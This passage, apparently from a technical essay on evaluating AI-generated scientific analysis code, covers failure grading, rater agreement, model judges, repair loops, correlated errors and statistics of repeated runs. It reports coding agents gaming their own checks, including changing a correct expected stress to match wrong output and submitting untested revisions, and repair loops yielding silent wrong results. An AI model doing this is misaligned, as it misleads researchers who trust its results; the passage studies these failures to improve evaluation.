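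For other pairs of systems, which one scores better can depend on the weights. The two models from the first section each got 45 of 100 scripts right, but the first had 50 crashes and 5 wrong results, and the second had 10 crashes and 45 wrong results. Suppose all the wrong results were silent. If a crash adds 1 penalty point and a silent failure adds 3, the first model totals 65 and the second 145, so the first is clearly better. If a crash adds 3 and a silent failure 1, the totals are 155 and 75, and the second is clearly better. With equal weights, they tie.

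An evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore make either model win. Evaluators need to fix the weights beforehand and publish them with the number of runs in each grade, so that readers can apply their own. For most scientific work, silent failures probably deserve the largest weight. Park and colleagues note that an agent can see a crash and recover from it, while a silent error may go unnoticed unless someone inspects the script.

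In one of their smaller tests, experts graded five simulation scripts from each of several tasks and setups. For a lithium task with the most basic setup, all five scripts had silent errors, which produce believable wrong answers. These errors came mostly or entirely from subtracting the motion of the wrong group of atoms. For a copper task with the strongest models, two of the five scripts had loud errors, which cause visible failures, and none had silent ones.

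### A grading procedure

Graders need written anchors, which are descriptions of each grade with concrete examples from the task. In the radiotherapy exercise that compared the two ways of ranking failures, physicists at first gave widely varying scores because they interpreted the failures differently. Their scores moved closer together after they discussed the failures as a group and rewrote each one as a specific scenario, so some of the change may be due to the discussion rather than the rewording.

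For the regional mean temperature, the anchors could look like this:

| Grade | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows the instructions, and the result is within tolerance | Cosine-weighted mean |
| Benign | Departs from the instructions, but the result is within tolerance and supports the same conclusion | Full cell areas instead of cosine weights |
| Flagged | The result is doubtful or wrong, and the output clearly warns the user | Unweighted mean with a note that it needs weights |
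| Silent | The result is wrong but plausible, with no warning | Unweighted mean |
| Obvious | Any specialist would reject the result at sight | 279 °C on New Year's Day |
| Crash | The script stops with an error or leaves out a required file | Table but no figure |

A script can identify crashes, so people only have to grade completed runs. Graders shouldn't know which system wrote the output, because they may expect more from a famous model. Someone should remove model names and other identifying marks from the files but leave any warnings to the user, since these affect the grade.

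Each grader should first see only what the user would receive and say whether they would accept it. They can then open the code and the reference result, and record the size of the error and whether the conclusion still holds. An error looks obvious once you know where it is, so a grader who starts with the reference result will probably call too many failures obvious.

Two people should grade every result, or at least a random sample, without discussing it. Park and colleagues used three graders, who examined each script independently, ran the simulation and then agreed on a grade. Researchers should keep the grades from before any discussion. In the radiotherapy study that used a cutoff of 100, two physicists scored the failures separately and settled their differences with the team, but nobody formally recorded those differences, so readers can't tell how often the physicists agreed.

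Averaging can also hide disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy* (2025), the highest individual risk score in one group of raters was 320, while the group's highest average was 207.

As the previous section showed, a high rate of agreement can mean little when most results get the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

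Suppose two graders each call 90 of the same 100 results correct and the other 10 silent failures, and they agree on 88. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The low value is justified because the graders agree on 84 correct results but only 4 silent failures. They disagree on the other 12, so the number of silent failures could be anything from 4 to 16.

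With more than two grades, some disagreements matter more than others. Confusing correct with silent changes the main finding much more than confusing correct with benign does. A weighted kappa can account for this, but its weights also need to be published. A simple table of one grader's grades against the other's is often more useful, because it shows which grades the graders confuse. If most disagreements are between benign and silent, the tolerance or the anchors need revising.

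Each delivered result should get one grade, however many mistakes the code contains. The usual rule is to grade by the worst error, as Rabanser and colleagues do for each task. Counting errors instead would make a long script with five trivial departures from the instructions look worse than a short one with a single fatal error. Mistakes that an agent corrected before delivering the result shouldn't count.

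When an output has both an obvious error and a silent one, the grader should mark it as an obvious failure, because the user would reject it. The grader should also log the silent error, because it will still be there after someone fixes the obvious one.

Grades from different projects shouldn't be averaged unless the projects used the same anchors. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected 475 high-risk failures with risk priority numbers. The scales and definitions behind those numbers varied between studies, and the review warns against using the numbers for any analysis.

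### Model judges

Grading by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a language model instead. This seems to work best for narrow factual questions. Park and colleagues had a model check each simulation script against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the time step was 1 fs. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the human experts' on all 50 scripts that both graded. But only the experts judged how severe the errors were.

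Scoring severity from 0 to 10 requires much more of a judge, which has to find the error, work out its effects and compare them with other possible harms. Without a reference result, the judge is in much the same position as the user and may miss the same silent failures. It would then give the most dangerous errors the lowest scores. Even with an expert's rubric, the judge in the microscopy benchmark from the previous section passed 27% of the items that a biologist had failed.

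Converting a judge's score into a weight can add further distortion. Rabanser and colleagues turn scores from 1.5 to 5.5 into a weight of 0.25, scores above 5.5 and up to 8 into 0.5, and anything higher into 1. A score of 6 therefore gets twice the weight of a score of 5.5. The conversion also changes the grade names, so the judge's "medium" errors become "low" in the final metric and its "high" errors become "medium".

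Rabanser and colleagues list the use of a model as judge among their study's limitations. Before anyone relies on such a judge for scientific work, it should grade a sample that two people have already graded. The sample should include a good number of known silent failures, so that the evaluator can report how many the judge missed. A better approach may be to have the model check facts about the code, a script measure the distance from the reference result, and people decide whether the conclusion has changed.

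### Rare disasters in a single score

Even accurate grades can mislead when averaged. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues report is an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those violations. An agent with violations of weight 0.25 in eight of 100 tasks therefore scores 0.98, and so does an agent with violations of weight 1 in two of 100 tasks. The first agent's violations may be trivial, while the second agent may have deleted two databases. Rabanser and colleagues also report a severity score, where higher is better, which is 0.75 for the first agent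 and 0 for the second.

Giving disasters larger weights only partly solves this problem, because the scores of enough minor errors will always add up to that of one disaster. Engineers deal with this by keeping the worst failures out of the sum. The Department of Defense's standard requires a separate list of catastrophic and critical failures. According to Quality Digest, the older automotive method also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

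An evaluator of AI-written analysis can describe each result in the worst grade individually, alongside the weighted score. For each one, readers need to know what the agent did, how far off the result was, which conclusion changed and whether there was any visible sign of the error. Setting a limit in advance also helps, such as failing any system that alters the raw data even once, regardless of its average score.

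Finding no disastrous errors in a small test is only weak reassurance. A disastrous error that happens in 1% of runs has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of not appearing in 30 runs, and about 300 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

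## What automatic debugging does to the errors

Many harnesses use self-debugging to remove crashes. Some repaired scripts are correct, and others finish with a wrong result. Whether self-debugging helps depends on how often each happens and how much worse a silent failure is than a crash.

### Why the loop acts only on crashes

A basic repair loop has four steps:

1. The harness runs the script.
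2. If the script stops with an error, the harness saves the traceback, which is Python's record of the type of error and the line where it happened.
3. The harness sends the model the original request, the failed script and the traceback, and the model writes a new version.
4. The harness runs the new version and goes back to step 2, until a script finishes or the allowed rounds run out.

Suppose a script for plotting regional mean temperature crashes because it uses the wrong variable name. The model corrects the name, and the next version runs but plots a mean without area weights. The debugging loop then stops because the script runs without an error. The weights were missing from the start, but before the repair the script produced no plot that someone could mistake for a correct result.

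Some scientific tools stop debugging by design once the code runs. *CoLLM* (2026), a tool for analyzing particle collisions, repairs a script until it runs or the tool reaches a maximum number of attempts. Most execution failures disappear within one or two rounds, which is good evidence that the loop fixes crashes but doesn't show that the physics is right.

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) uses information theory to explain why wrong answers are harder to repair than crashes. Python can detect a crash without knowing what the programmer wanted, and it usually does so near the faulty line. Detecting a wrong answer requires comparing it with the right one, and a failed comparison gives little indication of where the fault is. If the fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information,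 or five yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. Learning only that the answer is wrong gives at most one bit, and often far less. If exactly one of 1,000 possible edits would fix the program, trying one and failing rules out only that edit, which gives log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 999, or 0.0014 bits.

Their experiments fit this account. Four older open models had up to five repair attempts on general programming tasks. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on one benchmark, 93% on another and 100% on HumanEval. These tasks came with unit tests, so the models at least got feedback when an answer was wrong, which they wouldn't get after a silent failure.

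Telling a model that its analysis has failed helps somewhat. For CausalVerify, the benchmark of economic analyses, Zhang and colleagues gave the model one more attempt at 136 failed analyses, telling it only that its output had failed. The reported rates work out to 33 repairs among the 100 analyses that hadn't run and 8 among the 36 that had run but were wrong, a difference that could be chance. It is clearer that most repairs were mechanical (32 of 41), while the other 9 changed the reasoning.

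Agents can read their own output, so in principle they could notice a wrong result without being told. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents reproduce physics papers, they almost never traced a bad output to its cause unless the program also raised an error. In one electrodynamics task, the agent's scripts ran to the end but produced no data.

### The Earth system experiment

Zhou and colleagues measured how repair affects each kind of failure. Their seven tasks use five years of land and river output from E3SM, the US Department of Energy's Earth system model. The shortest task is a three-step summary of streamflow at six river gauges, and the longest takes 23 steps to compare modeled and observed water cycles in six river basins. Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4) tried each task four times, for a total of 168 runs.

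The model worked under two conditions. In the free-code condition, it received the file paths, variable names and grid structure and wrote a Python script from scratch. In the validated-tools condition, it received a catalog of 24 analysis tools maintained by specialists and returned a list of the tools to run, with their settings. A program called ESFlow checked this list against the catalog and ran the tools. The model could choose the tools and their order, but it couldn't change how a tool converted units or weighted grid cells.

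Every crashed run then went through up to three rounds of repair, while runs that had finished were left unchanged, even the obviously wrong ones.

| | Free code, before repair | Free code, after | Validated tools, before repair | Validated tools, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
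| Execution success rate, E | 34% | 70% | 86% | 92% |
| Task success rate, S | 5% | 9% | 82% | 85% |
| Conditional correctness, C | 16% | 13% | 94% | 93% |

With free code, repair doubled the share of scripts that ran but added less than four percentage points to the share that were correct. It got 61 crashed scripts to run, of which 6 were correct, 16 were obviously wrong and 39 were silently wrong. The share of believable results that were wrong rose from 75% to 81%. For a user, the bigger change is that the number of believable wrong results rose from 27 to 66.

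Whether repair made things worse overall depends on how much worse a silent failure is than a visible one. Let a crash or an obvious failure cost 1 point, a silent failure w points and a correct result nothing. The total cost is then

before repair: 132 + 27w

after repair: 87 + 66w

Repair removed 45 visible failures and added 39 silent ones, so the total went up if 39w is more than 45, which means w above about 1.15. The same threshold follows from the rescued scripts alone:

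break-even weight = 1 + correct results gained / silent failures gained = 1 + 6/39 = 1.15

This formula works for any repair loop. If a loop adds as many correct results as silent failures, it is worth running unless a silent failure is more than twice as bad as a visible one. A threshold of 1.15 is very low. Few scientists would consider the two kinds of failure almost equally bad, because a crash typically takes up a few minutes of someone's time, while a silent failure can end up in a paper.

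With validated tools, automatic repair got nine failed runs to execute, of which six were correct and three were obviously wrong. It added no silent failures, so it helped no matter how heavily those are weighted. After repair, all 84 runs by Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct.

Repair doesn't always work this badly on free code. On ScienceAgentBench, self-debugging raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's E from 51% to 92% while C stayed at about 35%, so S nearly doubled.

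### Where the new silent failures came from

Zhou and colleagues gave each failed run one main cause. A wrong file path or a mismatch between calendars raises an error that the model can act on. Three other kinds of mistake usually don't:

- **Units.** Some scripts converted certain variables from millimeters per second to millimeters per day and left others alone.
- **Averaging and weighting.** Some scripts counted coastal cells in full although part of each cell is sea.
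- **Algorithm.** Some scripts moved data between grids by simple interpolation, which doesn't preserve totals, or left out a step of the calculation.

These three kinds caused 24 of the 27 silent failures before repair. After repair, the runs with an averaging or weighting error rose from 24 to 36, and those with an algorithm error from 5 to 34. (The counts seem to include obvious failures, since 36 and 34 add up to more than 66.)

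Repair could have led to these errors in two ways. The mistake may already have been in the script, as with the unweighted mean, and the crash hid it. Or the model may have introduced it while fixing the crash. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both happen with free code but don't count them separately. In the validated-tools condition, Haiku 4.5 clearly introduced errors when its repairs to three water-balance workflows dropped the step that subtracts runoff. Comparing each repaired script with its first version would show where the error came from, which is possible with any harness that saves both.

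Validated tools protect against errors in the method but not against wrong settings. None of the runs that used them had a unit or weighting error, because the tools handle both. All eight silent failures in these runs came from o4-mini, mostly on the longer tasks. Its typical mistake was to enter the period 1985–1989 as a list of two years, so the tool loaded 1985 and 1989 and skipped the three years between. The tool still ran normally, and the repair loop never acted on these runs.

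The three strongest models produced 26 of the 39 new silent failures with free code. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that greater capability makes repaired code more convincing without making it more correct. It may also mean that stronger models fix more crashes and so have more repaired scripts that can be wrong, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When different models make the same mistake

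Having a second model do the same analysis and comparing the results can catch errors, but this works best when the two models make different mistakes. In the Earth system experiment, models often made the same ones. For the river gauge summary, five of the six models averaged daily flow into monthly means before computing the extremes, which smooths out floods. In another task, several models converted the units of the simulated data but not those of the observations.

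Similar patterns appear outside science. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of such questions. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, so replacing both models with better ones may not make their errors more independent.

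Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four agents five times each on 50 bugs in Python software. GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix in all five runs for 19 of the bugs, and Llama 4 did so for 33. The overlap Mehta reports implies that 17 bugs are on both lists. Unrelated lists of these lengths would share 12 or 13 (19 × 33 / 50), so the models fail on the same bugs more often than chance would predict. But much of the overlap exists because Llama 4 failed on most of the 50 bugs. Mehta also found that an agent's five wrong fixes for one bug resembled one another far more than fixes for different bugs did. I'd expect much of that anyway, because fixes for the same bug usually change the same part of the code.

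Models can also share a mistake because the task is unclear. The published summary of the river gauge task calls for "summary statistics" but doesn't specify whether the extremes should be daily or monthly. If most models depart from the reference in the same way, the evaluator should check whether the full instruction specifies which to use before blaming the models.

Correlated errors make cross-checking less effective, but it is still useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about software that several agents write to the same specification. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 analyses wrong, including 20 where they give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers would expose only 10 of each model's 30 errors. A disagreement would still reliably show that at least one model was wrong, but in 20 cases the models would agree on a wrong answer.

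### How much the Earth system result can bear

Bit-for-bit grading may have counted some harmless differences as silent failures. One of the listed errors is a GPT-5 script that calculated cell areas from the geometry of a sphere instead of reading the model's own area variable, which may make hardly any difference on a regular grid. Even the real mistake in GPT-5's water-balance figure changed the basin averages by only 1–2%. In September 2026, an anonymous referee in the journal's public review of the paper by Zhou and colleagues asked whether anyone had checked each silent failure to separate rounding differences and valid alternatives from real errors.

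Suppose half of the silent failures, both before and after repair, were actually acceptable. The rescued scripts would then have gained 25.5 correct results and 19.5 silent failures on average. Repair would have raised S from 13% to 29%, and the break-even weight would be 1 + 25.5/19.5, or 2.3. That is a much better record, though I think a silent failure is still more than 2.3 times as bad as a crash in most research. Repair would still have added many silent failures, but it would no longer be true that it added almost no correct results.

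The comparison between free code and validated tools has a different problem, which is that the reference results may not be independent of the tools. They came from hand-built workflows, and the referee points out that if these workflows used the same tools as the models, any error in a tool would appear in both sets of results and go unnoticed. The tools also contained the conventions that the free scripts got wrong. For example, a model that wrote free code had to guess whether the reference used monthly or daily extremes, while a model that called the right tool got the matching convention automatically.

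Zhou and colleagues had also improved the catalog during development. When an entry listed several evapotranspiration datasets without their internal variable names, every model they tested guessed the wrong variable, so they rewrote the entry. They acknowledge that the failure rates for free code depend on the prompt's wording, which they didn't try to optimize.

A fairer test would add a third condition in which the model writes unrestricted Python but can call the same 24 tools. If this code did as well as the ESFlow workflows, the benefit would come from having good tools, and restricting the model to them would be unnecessary.

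The repair loop was also the simplest possible. The models couldn't open the data, look at their figures or ask questions. Agents that inspect a file before writing code should avoid many of these crashes and some of the unit errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about loops that respond only to crashes than about current agents.

### Is it the feedback or the extra attempt?

Repairing a script gives the agent a second try, which sometimes succeeds by luck. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) separates the effect of diagnostic feedback from the effect of trying again, using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. After a failed run, 70% of retries with feedback gave the exact answer, compared with 67% without it. Even in the best condition, one in five scripts that ran gave a wrong answer without reporting an error.

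Adnan and Kuhn made a similar comparison on 1,014 programming attempts that still gave a wrong answer after five repairs. Six fresh attempts at each, without feedback, solved 227 of them. A repair loop that also showed the model the values of its variables, line by line, solved 299. On harder algorithmic problems, the fresh attempts solved slightly more, 29 out of 449 against the loop's 22. Detailed feedback can therefore help, but anyone who measures a repair loop should compare it with the same number of fresh attempts.

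### Loops that use more than error messages

Chakroborti and colleagues combined repair with two kinds of help given before the code runs. The first, clarification, matches the words of a request against the variable paths in the data file and adds the matching paths to the prompt. This made more scripts run but hardly increased the share of correct outputs. The second, retrieval, adds short examples of relevant code. It clearly raised the number of correct results for one model, Devstral, on MRI scans, where the examples could supply steps such as masking invalid pixels, but it made a smaller model, Magicoder, worse on NASA satellite data.

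Devstral then got up to six rounds of repair. On the satellite data, more scripts ran and more were correct after each round, because many of the initial errors were wrong paths or unsuitable operations on nested data. On simpler plotting tasks, most of the gain came in the first round. Repair helped little on the MRI scans, because the errors were in the processing itself.

This loop also accepted any script that ran. Chakroborti and colleagues argue that users generally find an incorrect output easier to fix than a crash. This is plausible for a blank map, but a user who doesn't notice an error won't try to fix it. Their grading puts all incorrect outputs into one category, so we can't tell how many were silent.

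*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* used a more demanding stopping rule. Five models wrote programs for quantum-computing methods, and the harness compared each program's result with the answer from a conventional solver. If the program crashed or its result didn't match within a tolerance, the model received the output or error message and tried again, for up to ten attempts.

| Problem | Correct after 1 attempt | After 5 | After 10 |
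|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic spins (Ising model) | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Dividing a network (MaxCut) | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Particle physics (Schwinger model) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Electrons in a solid (Fermi–Hubbard model) | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The gains on the two easier problems are large, but the study didn't compare the loop with fresh attempts. If each attempt at the Ising problem had an independent 29.5% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.705⁵), slightly more often than with the loop. The real figure for fresh attempts would be lower because some models were much better than others, but luck could still explain a good part of the gain.

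The harness used the reference answer in every run to decide whether to continue. In half of the runs, the model was also shown that answer, which made no significant difference. Because every run relied on the reference answer, this doesn't support the paper's conclusion that developers may be able to get correct programs in a few rounds without one. Of GPT-5.2's 43 failed attempts at the hydrogen problem, about 39 ran but gave a wrong number. A loop that stopped as soon as the code ran would have returned those wrong numbers as results.

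### Agents that test their own code

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, from November 2026, is closer to current practice. It covers finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 17 tasks five times each. The setups were single-shot runs, a minimal harness called SimpleAgent that let the models run and revise code, and the general-purpose agent OpenHands. The instructions specified the equations and numerical methods in detail, leaving fewer scientific choices open than a typical analysis request.

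| | Single-shot | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 301 (59%) | 355 (70%) | 322 (63%) |
| Submitted wrong code | 209 failures of all kinds | 146 | 103 |
| Submitted nothing | | 9 | 85 |

Running and revising code helped on average, but unevenly. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 33% to 66% with SimpleAgent, while Kimi K3's fell from 62% to 53% with OpenHands, partly because the model used up its token budget. The study doesn't divide the single-shot failures into crashes and wrong results, so it can't show whether the harnesses turned crashes into wrong results.

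SimpleAgent let an agent submit only if its latest run ended without an error. Even so, 29% of its submissions were wrong, as were 24% of OpenHands submissions. The agents had done some testing in all 249 of these cases. Three language models classified the weaknesses in the tests, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed, so the shares below are approximate. One case can have several weaknesses.

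| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73% | Testing only a perfect cube, when the code failed on distorted shapes |
| Checks too general | 70% | Confirming that a matrix is symmetric and taking this as proof that the method is right |
| Test and code share an error | 29% | Misreading a material property in the same way in both |
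| Test changed to fit the code | 12% | Replacing a correct expected stress with one that matched the wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6% | Submitting an untested revision that produced impossible negative values |
| Tolerance too loose | 4% | Accepting an error larger than the displacement itself, so that zero would pass |

Writing good tests seems to be a separate skill from writing good code. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at single-shot coding, with 87% correct, but on average only 50% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on coding and 83% on tests.

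The researchers therefore tried giving coding and testing to different models. The tester could run the coder's program but couldn't read its source code, and only the tester could approve a submission. In one run, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then tested other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, four still failed. Astra added a test that shifted the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

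With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 for Astra's single-shot code. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, only one more than for Fable's single-shot code. Neither model was tested alone in SimpleAgent, so some of Astra's gain may come simply from running and revising its code. Across the two pairings, the tester approved all 16 wrong submissions.

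## Repeating runs, stating uncertainty and scoring multi-step work

A second attempt can succeed by luck alone, so a score from one run per task also depends partly on luck. Evaluators have to repeat runs to find out how much.

### Why the same prompt gives different code

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Output can still vary between runs at temperature 0, because a server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model picks.

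Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so a tiny difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which a model had to add a method to a Python class. The first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

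One study tested three open models on 500 software tasks, with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve setups ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores vary less.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior being measured. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same harness. Evaluators should use the temperature that users will use and reduce the noise by repeating runs.

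### The mean, at least one success, and all successes

Three summaries of repeated runs are common. The mean, or task success rate (S), is the share of all runs that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to be right every time.

If every task has a 30% chance of success and k is 3, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the chance of three successes is 0.3³, or 3%. But a mean of 30% can also come from a model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others:

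| | Mean | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 30% chance | 30% | 66% | 3% |
| 30% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Real agents fall in between. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. Stronger models are also inconsistent across runs. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 58.8% all three times.

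Evaluators usually run each task n times, with n larger than k, and count the c successes. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator then averages over tasks. The first formula counts the groups of k runs that contain no success and subtracts their share from 1. With 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, 35 of the 120 possible groups contain no success, so pass@3 is 71%. Only one group contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 0.8%.

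Putting a measured success rate p straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues show in their work on Codex, which introduced the standard estimator. For the observed 30%, this shortcut gives 66%. The corresponding shortcut for pass^k gives estimates that are too high on average.

A high pass@k helps only a user who can tell which of the k results is right. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% when the unit tests were used to select from 100 attempts. When the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token was selected instead, it solved 44.5%. A scientist who has three different regional means and no reference result also lacks a test for selecting the right one. For most users of analysis code, S and pass^k are therefore more relevant than pass@k.

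### What best-of-three reporting did to ScienceAgentBench

The best-of-three success rates in the section on correctness are pass@3 figures, because Chen and colleagues chose each task's best run first by success and then by whether the code ran. They also published the averages, which are much lower:

| Model and harness | E, average | E, best of three | S, average | S, best of three | C, average | C, best of three |
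|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 36.0% | 51.0% | 11.8% | 17.7% | 33% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debugging | 84.0% | 92.2% | 22.9% | 32.4% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, self-debugging | 71.2% | 83.3% | 14.7% | 22.6% | 21% | 27% |
| o1-preview, self-debugging | 84.6% | 92.2% | 27.1% | 42.2% | 32% | 46% |

A user who ran Claude once with self-debugging could expect a correct result 22.9% of the time, not 32.4%. Averaging also reduces o1-preview's lead over Claude from 9.8 points to 4.2. GPT-4o's average of 14.7% matches the figure *SciNav* later reported for the same version, so the two projects seemed to disagree because they used different counting rules.

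Self-debugging also looks worse on average than in the best-of-three figures, where it left Claude's conditional correctness, C, at about 35%. On average, C fell from 33% to 27%, and the share of all runs that finished with a wrong result rose from 24% to 61%. Self-debugging still nearly doubled S.

### How much a small number of runs can show

Paimon, the multi-agent system for simulating atoms, had four silent failures in 30 runs on the lithium task. The observed rate is 13%, but another 30 runs could easily give two failures or seven. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate might be from the observed one, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion:

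[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With four failures in 30 runs, the interval goes from 5% to 30%.

With no failures in 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate goes from 0 to 11%. A rule of thumb for the upper limit after zero failures is 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 10% here. Code generation that produced no failures in 30 runs could therefore still fail silently in one in ten analyses.

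The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0 ± 0 for a record with no failures, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this and other intervals on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely did well at every sample size. Either can be computed in a line or two of Python.

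Two systems can really differ even when their intervals overlap, so the comparison should use the interval for the difference. The single agent that Park and colleagues compared with Paimon had 12 silent failures in 30 runs, for an interval of 25% to 58%, which overlaps Paimon's slightly. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of 4 to 46 percentage points for the difference. Paimon was probably safer on this task, but how much safer is very uncertain.

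### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Thirty runs of one task are enough for a rough estimate of how a system does on that task, but no number of runs on it will show much about how the system does on others. If an evaluator runs 20 tasks five times each and 60 of the 100 runs succeed, treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. But if each task either always succeeds or always fails, the evaluator has only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 11 points.

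The simplest correction is to average the runs of each task and calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller also gives a general formula for related questions, such as several questions about the same passage. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Scientific tasks can also be related. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from 44 papers, and tasks that share a dataset may succeed or fail together, so it would be safer to treat each paper as one group.

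Extra repeats soon add little precision. Miller considers a case where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain. Going from one run per task to two reduces the variance of the score by a third, and going to four halves it, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, 100 tasks with one run each give a standard error of 5 points, while 20 tasks with five runs each give 7.6. An evaluator who mainly wants to estimate S should therefore add tasks first. Repeats are still necessary for pass^k, which can't be estimated from a single run per task.

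Resampling by task, also known as a cluster bootstrap, handles all three summaries. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses it as follows:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn task, including failed and incomplete ones.
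3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

To compare two systems, the evaluator keeps both systems' runs for each drawn task and recalculates the difference. This pairing removes the variation from some tasks being hard for both systems. Suppose two systems try the same 100 tasks once each. The first solves 60 and the second 50, with 15 tasks solved only by the first and 5 only by the second. The interval for the difference is about −4 to 24 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and 1.5 to 18.5 points with it. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) calculates both clustered and paired intervals.

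Resampling works poorly when there are few tasks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small samples, and when questions were grouped, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size. This matters for the Earth system experiment, whose 168 free-code runs came from seven tasks. Its percentages describe those seven tasks fairly well but are much weaker evidence about Earth system analysis in general.

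The smaller the difference an evaluator wants to detect between two systems on a fixed set of tasks, the more runs each system needs. With the typical variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found on their 500 tasks, an evaluator needs 2 full runs per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, 9 for a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement. Scores on a benchmark of 100 similar tasks would vary more from run to run, so an evaluator would need about five times as many runs. Many published improvements of two or three points are based on a single run.

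### How errors compound over many steps

The number of steps in an analysis also affects its chance of success. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself once per step:

| Steps | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 23 | 31% |

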